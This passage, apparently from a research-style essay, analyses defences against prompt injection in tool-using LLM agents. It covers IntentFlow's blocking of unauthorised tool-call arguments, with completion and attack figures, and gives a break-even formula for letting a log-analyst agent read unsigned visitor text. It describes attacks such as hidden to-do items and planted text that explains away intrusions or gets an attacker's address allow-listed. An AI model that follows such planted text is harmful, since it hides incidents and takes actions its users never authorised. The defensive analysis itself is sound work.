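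They also assume that people approve the right things. An endorsement needs more care than a single approval because it covers everything in the text. If an attacker had added an eleventh item to the to-do list and the user missed it, the agent could carry it out without asking again.

### From 14 completed tasks to 28

Controls on actions can shift work to people even if every role may read everything. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) describes IntentFlow, which compares the important details of each tool call with the user's request. If a user wants a summary sent to "my manager" and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, IntentFlow blocks the call because the user never authorised that recipient, even though the directory is trusted.

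In one test, an agent had to query endpoints, the network addresses of services such as databases. With the strict version of IntentFlow, which blocks any endpoint it can't match to the request, the agent completed 14 of 30 harmless tasks (46.7%). With a version that prompts the user about unmatched endpoints, it completed 28 (93.3%). Neither version let any of the 30 attacks through.

Ameur and colleagues attribute the loss to endpoints that the system couldn't trace or resolve. But a third version, designed to let calls through when a check was inconclusive, completed no more harmless tasks and allowed five attacks, so the exact cause is unclear. Hidden text didn't cause the loss, because IntentFlow doesn't hide anything from the planner.

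This test was also unusually difficult for IntentFlow. On the main benchmark, the strict version blocked none of 200 ordinary harmless tasks and 4 of 50 difficult ones. But in those tests it was given a correct record of what the user wanted, which in a real deployment would have to be inferred from the request.

The 93.3% figure and some of the protection depend on a user who always answers correctly. In another test, 50 attacks used wrong values from trusted sources. The version with confirmation referred 40 of them to the simulated user, who refused every one. At the 13.6% refusal rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's comparison, about 35 of those 40 attacks would have succeeded. People handling their own company's money would probably be more careful, but they are unlikely to refuse all 40.

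### A break-even point for unseen events

All four groups measured work that somebody had requested, so their results can't give a rate for unseen events. A simple calculation can still show what the loss of coverage depends on.

Suppose the company's web server signs the fields that it fills in itself and leaves visitors' text unsigned. The company has to decide whether the log analyst may read the unsigned text. Let

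- $u$ be the share of incidents that are visible only in unsigned data,
- $c$ be the chance that reading unsigned data spoils the analyst's judgement of an incident it would otherwise have detected from signed data,
- $s$ be the chance that an attacker manages to hide an incident that is visible only in unsigned data.

The password guessing from 203.0.113.9 falls under $c$, because the server recorded the failed logins and the fake notice gave a harmless explanation for them. An SQL injection attempt that consists of one odd request falls under $u$.

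Assume that the analyst has the same skill under both rules. It detects an incident with probability $d$ when the evidence is available and nothing misleads it. The share of all incidents it detects is then

$$\text{withholding: } d(1-u)$$

$$\text{admitting: } d\,[(1-u)(1-c) + u(1-s)]$$

Withholding detects more only if

$$(1-u)\,c > u\,(1-s).$$

The left side is the share of incidents that withholding keeps from being explained away, and the right side is the share that it hides. The skill $d$ cancels out. The table shows two invented cases with $d = 1$.

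| | Much evidence is unsigned | Little evidence is unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $s$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saved by withholding, $(1-u)c$ | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Lost by withholding, $u(1-s)$ | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Detected per 100 incidents if withheld | 60 | 95 |
| Detected per 100 incidents if admitted | 74 | 78.5 |

Admitting the text wins easily in the first case, even though attackers hide half of the incidents that are visible only there. Withholding wins in the second. The two rules do equally well when

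$$u = \frac{c}{c + 1 - s},$$

which is about 17% with the first case's values of $c$ and $s$, and about 29% with the second's.

### Finding realistic values

Every malicious log in Pandey and Bhujang's attack tests contained planted text, so to get $c$, the company would have to multiply the success rates they measured by the share of attackers who plant text. If one in ten attackers planted text and it worked three times out of four, $c$ would be 0.075.

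The share $u$ is harder to estimate. Using the company's own records gives too low a number, because they contain only detected incidents. If the analyst has never read visitors' text, the records will be missing most incidents that were visible only there, so the estimate of $u$ will be close to zero and withholding the text will seem not to reduce coverage.

It would be better to estimate $u$ separately for each kind of attack. It is probably low for password guessing and could be very high for attacks that need only one request. The company might then withhold visitors' text when the analyst investigates failed logins and allow it when the analyst investigates odd database requests.

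### False alarms, harmful actions and attackers who adapt

The calculation counts detected incidents but not false alarms, which could rise or fall. Visitors' text might help the analyst recognise a harmless burst of errors, or it might contain a joke that looks like an attack.

The inequality also leaves out harmful actions. A misled planner can put an attacker's address on the allow list, which may be much worse than a misled analyst missing an incident. The inequality is therefore a reasonable guide for roles that only read and report, but a poor one for roles with tools that change things. It also gives every incident the same weight, so a stolen customer database counts the same as a defaced web page.

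These numbers will also change as attackers adapt. If attackers learn that the analyst can't read visitors' text, they can switch to attacks that are visible only in that text, which raises $u$. If they learn that the analyst can read it, more of them will plant explanations, which raises $c$ and $s$.

The company could also have the analyst record a first finding before a quarantined reader opens the visitors' text. If employees always kept a correct first finding, planted text could no longer spoil it, and $c$ would fall to zero. The analyst would then detect 80 of 100 incidents in the first case and 97.5 in the second, more than under either simple rule. But an employee would have to compare the two findings each time they differed. How often that happens depends mostly on how many harmless requests look suspicious to the reader, which could be many on a public web server.
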